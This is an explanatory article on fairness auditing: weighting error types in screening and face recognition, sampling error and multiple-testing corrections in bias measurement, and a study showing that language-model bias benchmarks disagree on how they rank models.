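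The false omission rate is more useful when a program can help more people. An HIV clinic wanted to predict which patients would drop out of care, and it could offer extra support to about 10 percent of them. Here, the false omission rate was the share of patients not selected for support who then dropped out. Under a rule meant to imitate the clinicians' judgment, it was 10.7 percent for white patients and 7.7 percent for African-American patients. Under the model, it was 8.6 and 7.2 percent. The gap fell from 3.0 to 1.4 percentage points, and both groups were better off.

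Singapore's Veritas project, which helps banks check their systems against national fairness principles, also begins with the purpose of a system. Its first phase covered credit scoring and customer marketing, according to webinar slides from Télécom Paris (2021). A bank first describes the system's objectives and context, then examines its data and models for unintended bias, and then measures disadvantage. Gradient Institute's *Assessing AI fairness in finance* describes how the people responsible for the system answer 18 questions and an independent assessor judges their answers. Starting with the purpose makes sense for these two uses, because a customer wrongly refused a loan usually loses more than one who misses an advertisement.

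### One primary test

An auditor who knows which error matters most can base the verdict on the test for that error. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration, examined whether online identity checks could keep some groups from government services. It judged equity by false negative rates alone, since a false negative locks out a genuine applicant.

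If an auditor uses a single test, no other result can mask a severe gap, but the auditor will miss any harms that the test does not measure. For example, a false match in an identity check can let an impostor claim benefits in someone else's name, and some groups may be more exposed to this than others. A useless model can also pass a single test easily. If the hospital looked only at the gap in true positive rates, a model that marked everyone positive would show no gap.

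### Giving each test a weight

A weighted average keeps all the tests but lets some count more:

$$\bar{g}_w = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Suppose the hospital gives the gap in true positive rates a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the other five tests. The other gaps average 0.018 for model A and 0.083 for model B, so the scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.400\,w + 0.018\,(1-w) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.100\,w + 0.083\,(1-w)$$

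Model A's disadvantage in detection is 0.300, and its average advantage on the other tests is 0.065. The scores are equal when the weight on detection is w = 0.065/(0.065 + 0.300), or about 0.18. Equal weights give each test 0.167, so the hospital switches to model B if it makes detection only slightly more important than the other tests.

Detection would need a much larger weight for model B to beat a third hypothetical model, C. Model C detects 40 of the 50 ill people in group 1 and 32 of the 50 in group 2, and raises 50 false alarms in group 1 and 40 in group 2. It detects fewer ill people than model B in both groups, and its detection gap is larger, at 0.160, but its other five gaps are tiny.

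| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| Mean of the other five gaps | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| Weighted average, w = 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.086 | **0.033** |
| Weighted average, w = 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.092 | **0.084** |
| Weighted average, w = 0.6 | 0.247 | **0.093** | 0.099 |

Even with half the weight on detection, the hospital would choose model C. It would have to raise the weight above about 0.56 to choose B. More weight on detection makes a gap there harder to offset, but smaller gaps on the other tests can still offset it. At w = 0.5, cutting each of the other five gaps by one percentage point offsets a one-point increase in the detection gap.

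Putting extra weight on one test also makes severe gaps on the others easier to hide, because less weight is left for them. Suppose the hospital accepts any model with a weighted average of at most 0.1. At w = 0.5, a gap in detection above 0.20 is enough to reject a model. But each of the other tests has a weight of only 0.1, so a gap of 0.90 in positive predictive values adds just 0.09, and the model can still pass. With equal weights, a gap of that size would be enough to reject it.

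### Setting stricter limits on the tests that matter most

The hospital can avoid this by giving each test its own limit. It might allow a gap of up to 0.15 in true positive rates and 0.20 on the other tests. Model B passes, but models A and C fail because their gaps in true positive rates exceed 0.15.

The hospital can also use these limits to rank the models. It divides each gap by its limit and takes the largest result as the model's score, which is 2.67 for model A, 0.67 for B and 1.07 for C. A score above 1 means the model breaks at least one limit. The scores reflect the purpose of the task, as weights would, but a good result on one test cannot offset a bad one on another. The hospital still has to justify the limits and, as with any veto, allow for unequal base rates.

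Aequitas also applies limits to individual tests. The user sets a tolerance τ, and every group's ratio to a reference group must lie between τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.8, the accepted range is 0.8 to 1.25. The user follows the fairness tree to decide which failures to take seriously.

### Explicit weights in face recognition

Face recognition researchers have built weights for different errors into their fairness scores. A face verification system compares two images and declares a match if their similarity is above a threshold. Its false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that it accepts, and its false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects.

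The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, which de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, introduced, takes the largest difference between any two groups on each error rate and combines the two:

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \left[\alpha\,\Delta_{\text{FMR}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{FNMR}}\right]$$

A score of 1 means the groups have equal error rates. The part in brackets is a weighted average of two gaps between groups, and α is the weight on the gap in false matches. A bank that uses face verification at its cash machines might choose a low α, because it mainly wants to avoid turning away genuine customers from some groups more than others. Border control might choose a high α, because false matches are critical there.

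To test the score, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel invented an unfair system with three groups. At one threshold, its false match rates are 0.002, 0 and 0, and its false non-match rates are 0.016, 0.092 and 0.304. The score is 0.74 with α = 0.1, 0.86 with α = 0.5 and 0.97 with α = 0.9. A border agency could report a score of 0.97 for a system that rejects 30 percent of genuine travelers in one group and less than 2 percent in another. The false matches are also unevenly spread, since all the recorded ones are in a single group.

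The score stays high because false matches are rare. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, using error rates for 126 algorithms and eight demographic groups, copied by hand from a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one sample, false match rates range from 0.001 to about 0.05 percent, and false non-match rates from 1.29 to 6.54 percent. The highest false match rate is about 50 times the lowest, but the difference is only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 5.25 for false non-matches.

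A weight expresses importance only if the gaps it multiplies are on comparable scales. If an agency set α to 0.9 to make false matches nine times as important as false non-matches, false matches would still contribute only about 8 percent of the combined disparity in this sample. Across all the algorithms, Howard and colleagues found that false matches typically contributed half of the disparity only when α reached 0.99. With α at 0.5, more than 95 percent of the scores were between 0.9 and 1, which makes very unequal systems look almost fair.

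### Ratios and Gini coefficients

NIST's scientists proposed the Inequity Rate, which uses ratios instead of differences:

$$\text{IR} = \left(\frac{\max \text{FMR}}{\min \text{FMR}}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{\max \text{FNMR}}{\min \text{FNMR}}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

For the sample above, the ratios are about 50 and 5, and with α = 0.5 the score is about 16. Both errors now have a substantial effect. But the score has no upper limit, and the auditor cannot calculate it if any group has no errors. It also lets a low ratio compensate for a high one, because its logarithm is a weighted average of the logarithms of the two ratios. With α = 0.5, halving one ratio exactly offsets doubling the other.

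*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes another NIST measure, the Worst-case Error-Rate Metric. It divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, then combines the results for the two errors in the same way. Using the mean makes the score depend less on the best group, although a rate of zero for any group still leaves the ratio undefined.

Howard and colleagues proposed a third formula, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For error rates x in n groups with mean x̄, the version they use is

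$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}, \qquad \text{GARBE} = \alpha\,G_{\text{FMR}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{FNMR}}$$

G is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors are in one group. It is a relative measure, so rare errors can count as much as common ones. On the NIST data, false matches and false non-matches contributed equally when the weight α was about 0.4, much closer to what a user would expect.

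GARBE fixes the scale problem, but its average can still hide a severe bias on one test. With α = 0.5, a system with Gini coefficients of 0 and 0.6 gets the same score as one with 0.3 and 0.3. Howard and colleagues also warn that an auditor can lower a Gini coefficient by merging groups. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two gives counts of 10 and 10 and a coefficient of 0. They recommend that auditors report which groups they used and the size of each.

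All these fairness scores depend on the errors at a particular threshold. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) proposes comparing the groups' distributions of similarity scores instead. Two systems with different distributions can make about the same errors at the current threshold, but their errors may differ if the operator changes it.

### Keeping the errors separate

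In 2022 NIST published a draft report on how to summarize demographic differences. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the agency compared several statistics and found none fully suitable. Very low error rates were one difficulty. If an algorithm rejects 0.01 percent of one group and 0.1 percent of another, the ratio between the two rates is 10. An algorithm that rejects 5 percent of both groups has a ratio of 1, even though it rejects a larger share of each.

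The leading candidate was the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean, which NIST reported separately for each error. Most algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but between about 6 and more than 300 for false matches. An algorithm from the company Corsight scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches, so its false non-match rates were almost equal, while its highest false match rate was over 20 times the geometric mean. Corsight claimed to lead in reducing bias, and its false match score was low compared with many rivals' scores. But a buyer who saw only the false non-match score would not have known how much the false match rates varied.

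*FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page for its current results, still lists false match rates and false non-match rates in separate tables. Each table gives several summary statistics, including the Gini coefficient, and a note explains that the relative importance of the two errors is "highly application dependent." The false match rates come from comparing pairs of high-quality portraits, while the false non-match rates come from comparing portraits with airport photographs at a stricter threshold. Because the photographs and thresholds differ, a buyer who combined the two rates with weights would get a score that doesn't describe any system in use.

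The international standard for such evaluations, ISO/IEC 19795-10, also gives combined scores a minor role. Its drafters had dropped them at one stage, according to slides by Vemury and Howard (2022), *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, which list aggregate measures as "now deprecated." The final version from ISO (2024) defines an "aggregate equitability measure," but the method for calculating one is in an informative annex, which is guidance and not a requirement. The main text covers differences, ratios, the worst rate relative to the geometric mean, and Gini coefficients. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide what level of disparity is acceptable.

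### Who sets the weights

In most of these methods, the people who run or regulate a system decide which errors matter. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel call α a "business/application decision." Saleiro and colleagues wrote the fairness tree from the decision maker's perspective and designed it with policymakers. Veritas adds an independent assessor, but the bank's staff describe the objectives. Monnier and colleagues point out, in discussing weights for demographic groups, that weights encode normative priorities.

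The weakness of this arrangement is that it leaves out patients, defendants and travelers, who know more about how errors harm them but don't attend procurement meetings. A bank loses money when its cash machine accepts an impostor and loses customers when it rejects genuine ones, so it has reasons to care about both errors. But it may care less about who is affected by them.

There is little evidence here on what weights the people scored by the models would choose. Saleiro and colleagues collected feedback from data scientists and policymakers but did not report asking the people being scored. Howard and colleagues say the link between mathematical measures of fairness and people's perception of it is under-researched. They suggest that people might consider some uses of face recognition unfair even if the error rates were perfectly equal, in which case no choice of α would make those uses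 seem fair.

Asking people to rate the importance of each test would probably not produce usable weights, because weights determine how much of one disparity to accept in exchange for reducing another. The question has to describe that trade. The hospital could show patients what would happen under each model, such as how many ill people it would miss in each group and how many healthy people it would send for a biopsy. Their answers would then reflect harms they understand, although ill and healthy people, or members of groups 1 and 2, might still disagree.

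The switching point can make such disagreement easier to handle. Patients can choose between models A and B without agreeing on an exact weight for detection, because anyone who would give it at least 20 percent of the total should choose B. If model C is also available, people who would give detection 50 percent and 60 percent choose different models, and the hospital has a conflict to resolve.

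Whoever chooses the weights should choose them before seeing the results. Otherwise the supplier of model A can argue for a weight of 0.17 on detection and the supplier of model B for 0.19, and both weights will seem reasonable. ISO's standard requires testers to prepare a plan before an evaluation, naming the groups, the measures of disparity and the size of difference they are interested in. An auditor using a weighted score can put the weights in the same plan. Dataiku likewise advises developers to know which fairness metric they want to optimize before building a model.

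Sometimes there is a good reason to change the weights after the evaluation. The hospital might learn that its follow-up test will be a biopsy instead of a blood test, which makes false alarms more harmful. It should record the reason and publish the scores under both the old and the new weights, so patients can see whether the change altered the choice of model.

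## When a large gap may be chance

An auditor calculates each gap from a sample of people, so it will differ somewhat from the gap the model would show across the whole population. A hospital that judges models by their largest gap may therefore be reacting to chance. The best argument for averaging is that a single chance result has little effect on the average of many tests.

### The largest of several noisy gaps

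The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. About 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. If a model treats two groups equally, one test therefore has a 5 percent chance of giving a result outside its 95 percent range. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is

$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$$

Six tests on each of four models would give 24 results. If those results were independent, the chance would be 71 percent. Real tests overlap, so the true figures are usually lower.

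Suppose a perfectly fair model takes eight independent tests, each with a standard error of 0.08. Its largest gap will average about 0.14, and its mean gap about 0.06. The mean gap also varies less from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.04 for the largest gap.

But chance inflates the average too. The gaps are absolute values, so a chance result in favor of one group can't cancel a chance result in favor of the other. Adding more tests of this kind would bring the average closer to 0.06, not to the true value of zero.

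### Standard errors in the screening example

Only ill people count toward a true positive rate. If the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ ill people, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}_1(1-\text{TPR}_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\text{TPR}_2(1-\text{TPR}_2)}{n_2}}$$

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives similar formulas for other tests. Its printed formulas for the two predictive values mistakenly use the true positive and true negative rates. The table uses the predictive values themselves.

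| Test | A's gap | Standard error | B's gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| True positive rate | **0.400** | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| False positive rate | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 0.016 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.016 |

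Model A's gap in true positive rates is almost five standard errors from zero, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.56. If the model detected illness equally well in both groups, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than one audit in 10,000. Model B's interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so its gap of 0.10 could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be much larger.

The hospital chose model A because its average gap was 0.004 smaller. If the two models were tested on separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.03, so the data don't support the ranking. Testing both on the same patients would reduce the error, but it would stay well above 0.004 unless chance affected both models almost identically. The difference between their gaps in true positive rates is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.12 for separate samples. The evidence that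 model A is worse on detection is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is better on average.

A gap can also be statistically clear without being severe. Model A's gap of 0.021 in negative predictive values, based on about 900 people per group, is more than three standard errors from zero. Model B's gap of 0.10 in detection, based on 50 people per group, is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

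### Correcting an inflated summary

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that sampling error inflates the usual summaries of disparity across many groups. They examined six summaries, including the difference between the highest and lowest group, the mean distance from the average, and the variance. In simulations, they split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups of equal size. All six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew as the groups got smaller. An auditor could therefore find more bias across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true disparities were the same.

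For the variance, they could calculate the inflation exactly. If Y_k is the measured rate in group k, μ_k is the true rate, σ_k is the standard error and K is the number of groups, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y)] = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true rate of 0.8, so the true variance between groups was zero. Sampling added a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. An auditor would therefore see group rates with a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points, even though there was no disparity. The corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the variance added by sampling and replaces any negative result with zero.

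Lum and colleagues then computed intervals for the corrected variance by bootstrapping, or recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. These intervals failed badly because resampling adds noise of its own. A "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both the original noise and the noise from resampling. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which a 95 percent interval contained the true variance.

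| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues also trained an income classifier on the UCI Adult census data and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the model was fair, since the smallest racial group made up only 0.9 percent of the test data and the oldest age group 0.1 percent. Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee a fair system.

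Their paper concerns many groups on one test, but its reasoning also applies to many tests. On average, the square of a measured gap exceeds the square of the true gap by the square of the measurement's standard error. If the hospital subtracts this excess from each squared gap before taking the root mean square, model A's score falls from 0.165 to 0.157 and model B's from 0.094 to 0.085. Model B still has the better score, so the hospital can allow for noise without going back to the plain average.

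### Very small groups

Later work has concentrated on small groups, where noise has the largest effect. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticize fixed limits such as the tolerance of 0.1 in the Indian certification procedure. They tested selection rates on 20 random splits each of COMPAS and census data. The fixed limit flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance, and it missed statistically clear gaps in some large groups. For one small group of defendants, it gave opposite results in about half the splits.

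Their own test adjusts to the size of the group, but some groups are too small for it to audit. If a model rejects 90 percent of the population, a group whose members are all rejected still needs at least 35 members before the test can show that the model disadvantages it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a clean audit result looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group was too small to reveal one.

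Some rates can't be calculated in small samples. A true positive rate, for example, is undefined if nobody in the group is ill. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) count how often this happens for 21 metrics and propose smoothing a small group's counts with information from other groups.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) also pool information across groups. Their data on 5,000 diabetes patients included only six Hispanic women over 80, and 8 of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than ten patients. They estimated each group's rate partly from related groups, such as other patients of the same age, which was considerably more accurate than calculating each rate separately.

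This is a good use of averaging because it combines estimates of the same statistic for people who have something in common. But pooling can still pull the estimate for a group with an unusually high miss rate toward those of similar groups. Herlihy and colleagues limit that risk by letting the data for each combination override the pooled pattern when there is enough of it.

Dropping small groups is simpler and can change a study's conclusion. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested an adjustment meant to reduce disparities. The adjustment failed to improve 5 of the 14 cases that began with large gaps in selection rates, but each of those five results reversed after either excluding very small groups or setting the model's thresholds on separate data. However, an audit that excludes a group cannot detect bias against it.

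### Choosing the luckiest model

Sampling error can also make an unfair model look fair, especially when a developer has many models to choose from. Suppose twenty models all have a true gap of 0.10 in true positive rates, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.08. If the errors are independent, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one model will show a gap smaller than 0.02 in either direction. A developer who picked that model would probably see a larger gap on new patients.

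Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, whether or not the developer intends it. They trained four types of model to equalize selection rates between men and women, using Boston mortgage data and the German credit records. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times and trained every type of model on each split. The table shows the average gap over the ten splits, and the gap on the split where logistic regression looked best.

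| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one division | German credit, average | German credit, one division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Logistic regression | **20.1%** | **6.7%** | **9.2%** | **0.8%** |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of any other model, yet a developer who reported only the lucky division could present it as the fairest of the four. On the German credit data, logistic regression's average gap was hardly larger than the other models', but a single division made it look several times fairer.

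Choosing the model with the smallest average gap over several fairness tests does not avoid this problem. An average is less noisy than a single test result, so chance affects it less, but the best average found in a large search is probably still small partly by chance.

### One model with 28 scores

A developer can also change the score without changing the model. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) uses multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats a study under every reasonable combination of choices. Its models predicted whether low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as the type of model and how to group ages, produced 61,440 combinations.

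They then evaluated every model in 28 ways, always using Fairlearn's equalized odds difference as the fairness measure. They either compared white people with everyone else or compared every racial group separately, and either included or excluded certain small groups. They also used seven test populations, including everyone, only US citizens and only people in Los Angeles.

For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and from 0.02 to 1.00 under the others. Its score never exceeded 0.48 when the researchers merged all the minority groups into one, and was never below 0.33 when they compared the groups separately.

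Some of this spread is probably sampling error. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 percent of the data, and in a group that small a rate can easily be 0 or 1 by chance. Comparing every group separately includes this noise, and merging the groups removes both the noise and any real disparity between them. The study is therefore strong evidence that a single score is unreliable, but weaker evidence of how unfair any of the models were.

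Simson and colleagues advise developers to publish the results of every evaluation instead of choosing one. Running 28 evaluations of a finished model takes little compute because it requires no retraining. They also found that a random 1 percent of the combinations of design choices was enough to identify the choices that mattered most.

### Remedies and the disparities they miss

The simplest remedy is to publish a confidence interval for every gap. The hospital could then reject a model if the whole interval is above the allowed limit, accept it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise collect more data. With a limit of 0.2 on the gap in true positive rates, it would reject model A (0.24 to 0.56) and collect more data on model B (−0.06 to 0.26). If it instead treated every gap that might be chance as zero, it would accept model B based on only 50 ill people per group.

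An auditor who runs many tests should also correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With a standard error of 0.08, a gap must exceed 0.16 to be significant with one test, 0.21 with six and 0.25 with 24. Adding tests can therefore hide a severe gap under this correction, as it can in an average. Model A's gap of 0.40 exceeds all three cutoffs.

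A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are false. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no disparity. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to groups, but it works the same way for tests. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

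$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where α is the permitted share of false flags. The auditor flags that result and all those before it. Model A's gap in false positive rates has a p-value of about 0.011, the fourth smallest of six. At α = 0.05, Bonferroni would ignore it because its cutoff is 0.05/6 = 0.008, while Benjamini-Hochberg would flag it because its cutoff for the fourth result is 0.033.

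The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still misses real disparities. In one simulated setup in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), the paper's test combined with this procedure found only 47 percent of the groups whose treatment truly exceeded the limit.

How strict to be depends on which mistake is worse. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a strict standard to certify that a model is adequate for a group, because falsely certifying a model does more damage than falsely flagging it. All of its bounds must hold at once with 95 percent confidence. Its standard for flagging possible bias is looser and allows up to 10 percent of flags to be false on average. The paper uses this looser standard to search 58 subgroups in the COMPAS data for false positive rates more than five points above average. A hospital could make the same distinction. It could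 also avoid correcting its most important test for multiple comparisons by naming that test in advance as the sole basis for its verdict.

Neither kind of correction helps if the chosen model did better than the others by chance. To check for this, the developer needs data that was not used to choose the model. If the hospital held back half its patients for this check, it would have only 25 ill people per group to test on. The standard error of a typical gap in true positive rates would rise from 0.08 to 0.11, and the smallest significant gap from 0.16 to 0.22.

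Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep confidential test sets and update them regularly so that developers can't tailor models to them. The new data should also come from the place where the model will be used. When the researchers trained mortgage models on the county that includes Boston and tested them in a more rural area nearby, the gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 percent. A confidence interval calculated from the Boston data would not have accounted for that increase, because it only covers chance variation in samples from the same population.

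The remaining problem is that the audit must be large. If model B's true gap in detection is 0.10, an audit with 50 ill people per group has only about a one in four chance of finding it statistically significant. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the hospital would need to screen about 10,200 people instead of 2,000, according to Singh and colleagues' formula. Only about 510 of them would be ill, and healthy people add nothing to an estimate of the true positive rate. The hospital could therefore save most of the work by running the model on the records of patients it already knows to be ill, although those records would leave out people with undiagnosed illness.

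## Ten bias tests on ten language models

A language model can write letters, compare job applicants and answer medical questions, so no single confusion matrix describes it. Researchers usually test it for bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Buyers use the scores to compare models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten of these tests on the same ten models to examine whether the tests agree well enough to support such comparisons.

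### The tests and the models

Four of the models came from US companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick), five from Chinese companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiMo V2.5 and Kimi K2) and one from a European company (Mistral Large). Several now have newer versions, so the study is more useful as evidence about the tests than as a guide to choosing a model.

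The main experiment concerned gender and work. Guey and colleagues used 268 prompts covering 40 occupations and sent each prompt three times. They converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favored men or matched a stereotype and a negative score means it favored women. Parity is 0, so a model's gap on a test is the absolute value of its score.

| Test | What the model does | Average gap across models | Average signed score | Reliability |
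|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imaginary person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes recommendations | 0.14 | −0.04 | None |
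| BOLD | Writes freely, with the text scored for sentiment | 0.06 | −0.04 | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions with names swapped | 0.04 | 0.00 | None |
| BBQ | Answers questions without enough information | Near 0 | Not used | None |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups directly | Near 0 | Not used | 0.39 |

Reliability measures how similarly two halves of a test's prompts rank the models. It is 1 for perfect agreement, and "None" in the table means the estimate was negative. BiasAsker's reliability of 0.39 comes almost entirely from one unusual model, Gemini.

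BBQ and BiasAsker are saturated: nearly every model now gives the neutral answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page also lists BBQ as saturated. Guey and colleagues left both tests out of their main analysis. Including them would add two near-zero gaps to most models' averages, and GPT-5.2's average gap would fall from 0.21 over eight tests to 0.17 over ten.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the other eight tests all detect bias, because the confidence intervals for their average gaps exclude zero. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because chance errors in either direction also produce gaps. A better check is whether the average signed score keeps the same sign when the researchers resample the prompts. It did in at least 95 percent of resamples for the first five tests in the table and in 90 percent for BOLD, but in only 52 percent for Reference Letters and 51 percent for Discrim-Eval,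 about what chance would produce. The evidence of an overall tilt is therefore clear for five of the tests and doubtful for the other three.

### How far the rankings agree

To compare the rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They left out Claude, which refused to take the hiring test. Each of the eight tests then ranks nine models from 1, the least biased, to 9. Let R_i be the sum of model i's ranks, m the number of tests and n the number of models. The average rank sum is 40, and

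$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-40)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If the tests agreed perfectly, the rank sums would be 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 72. The sums from the published scores range only from 31 (GPT-5.2) to 47 (Gemini 3 Flash). Their squared distances from the mean of 40 total 270, compared with 3,840 for perfect agreement, so W is 0.07. Eight random rankings would give a W of about 0.12 on average, and 83 percent of such random sets would agree at least as well as the real tests did (p = 0.83).

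With so few models and tests, W would have to exceed 0.23 to be statistically significant. The study therefore rules out strong agreement but not a weak relationship.

Other researchers have found similar disagreement. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for nationality bias by three methods, using the same nationalities each time. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second when another language model judged the answers, and third when software compared their sentiment. *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics on eight models and found that even metrics of the same type often behaved independently.

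### The control with six weaker models

The tests might disagree only because the ten models are too similar to rank. To check this with a wider range of models, Guey and colleagues added GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open models and reran most of the tests. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA.

Agreement between the tests did not improve. W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones, and neither value is distinguishable from chance. The weaker group scored as more biased on only two of the six tests in this comparison. Guey and colleagues think the best explanation is that the tests measure different kinds of bias.

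The control alone doesn't establish this, because most of the tests were still very noisy. Noise limits the correlation between two tests to roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For BiasLab and OpinionQA, that limit is only about 0.17, even on the wider panel. The two most reliable tests, WinoBias and Hiring, could have provided stronger evidence, but the researchers did not run them on the weaker models.

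### Free text and forced choices

The direction of the scores is better evidence that the tests measure different things. Models tend to follow male stereotypes when they write freely (an average of +0.57 on Marked Personas) or resolve a pronoun (+0.27 on WinoBias), but they tend to favor women when they choose a candidate (−0.37 on Hiring) or respond to a mirrored statement (−0.38 on BiasLab). The same model might describe an imaginary engineer as a man and still pick the woman when two equally qualified engineers apply for a job.

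The division is only approximate. OpinionQA also makes the model choose an answer, but its results lean toward male stereotypes. Discrim-Eval, which has the model make decisions, shows no overall direction.

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age, using eight tests and 124 prompts for each. As with gender, the tests' rankings for class agreed no better than chance (W = 0.10, p = 0.82), and the direction of bias differed between tests. On the hiring test, models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions, a score of −0.96, while the score on Marked Personas was +0.30.

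For age, the rankings did agree more than expected by chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). But that result covers only seven models, because the other three each lacked a usable score on one test. It also stops being significant if the researchers exclude saturated tests, as they did for gender. The models favored younger candidates on the hiring test but leaned toward older ones on BiasLab, so the two forced-choice tests no longer showed bias in the same direction.

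Forced choices also prevent a model from calling two equal candidates equal. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumé comparisons, seven of nine models declared a tie at least 94 percent of the time when the instructions allowed it. Without that option, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate appeared first. One forced comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared once ties were allowed.

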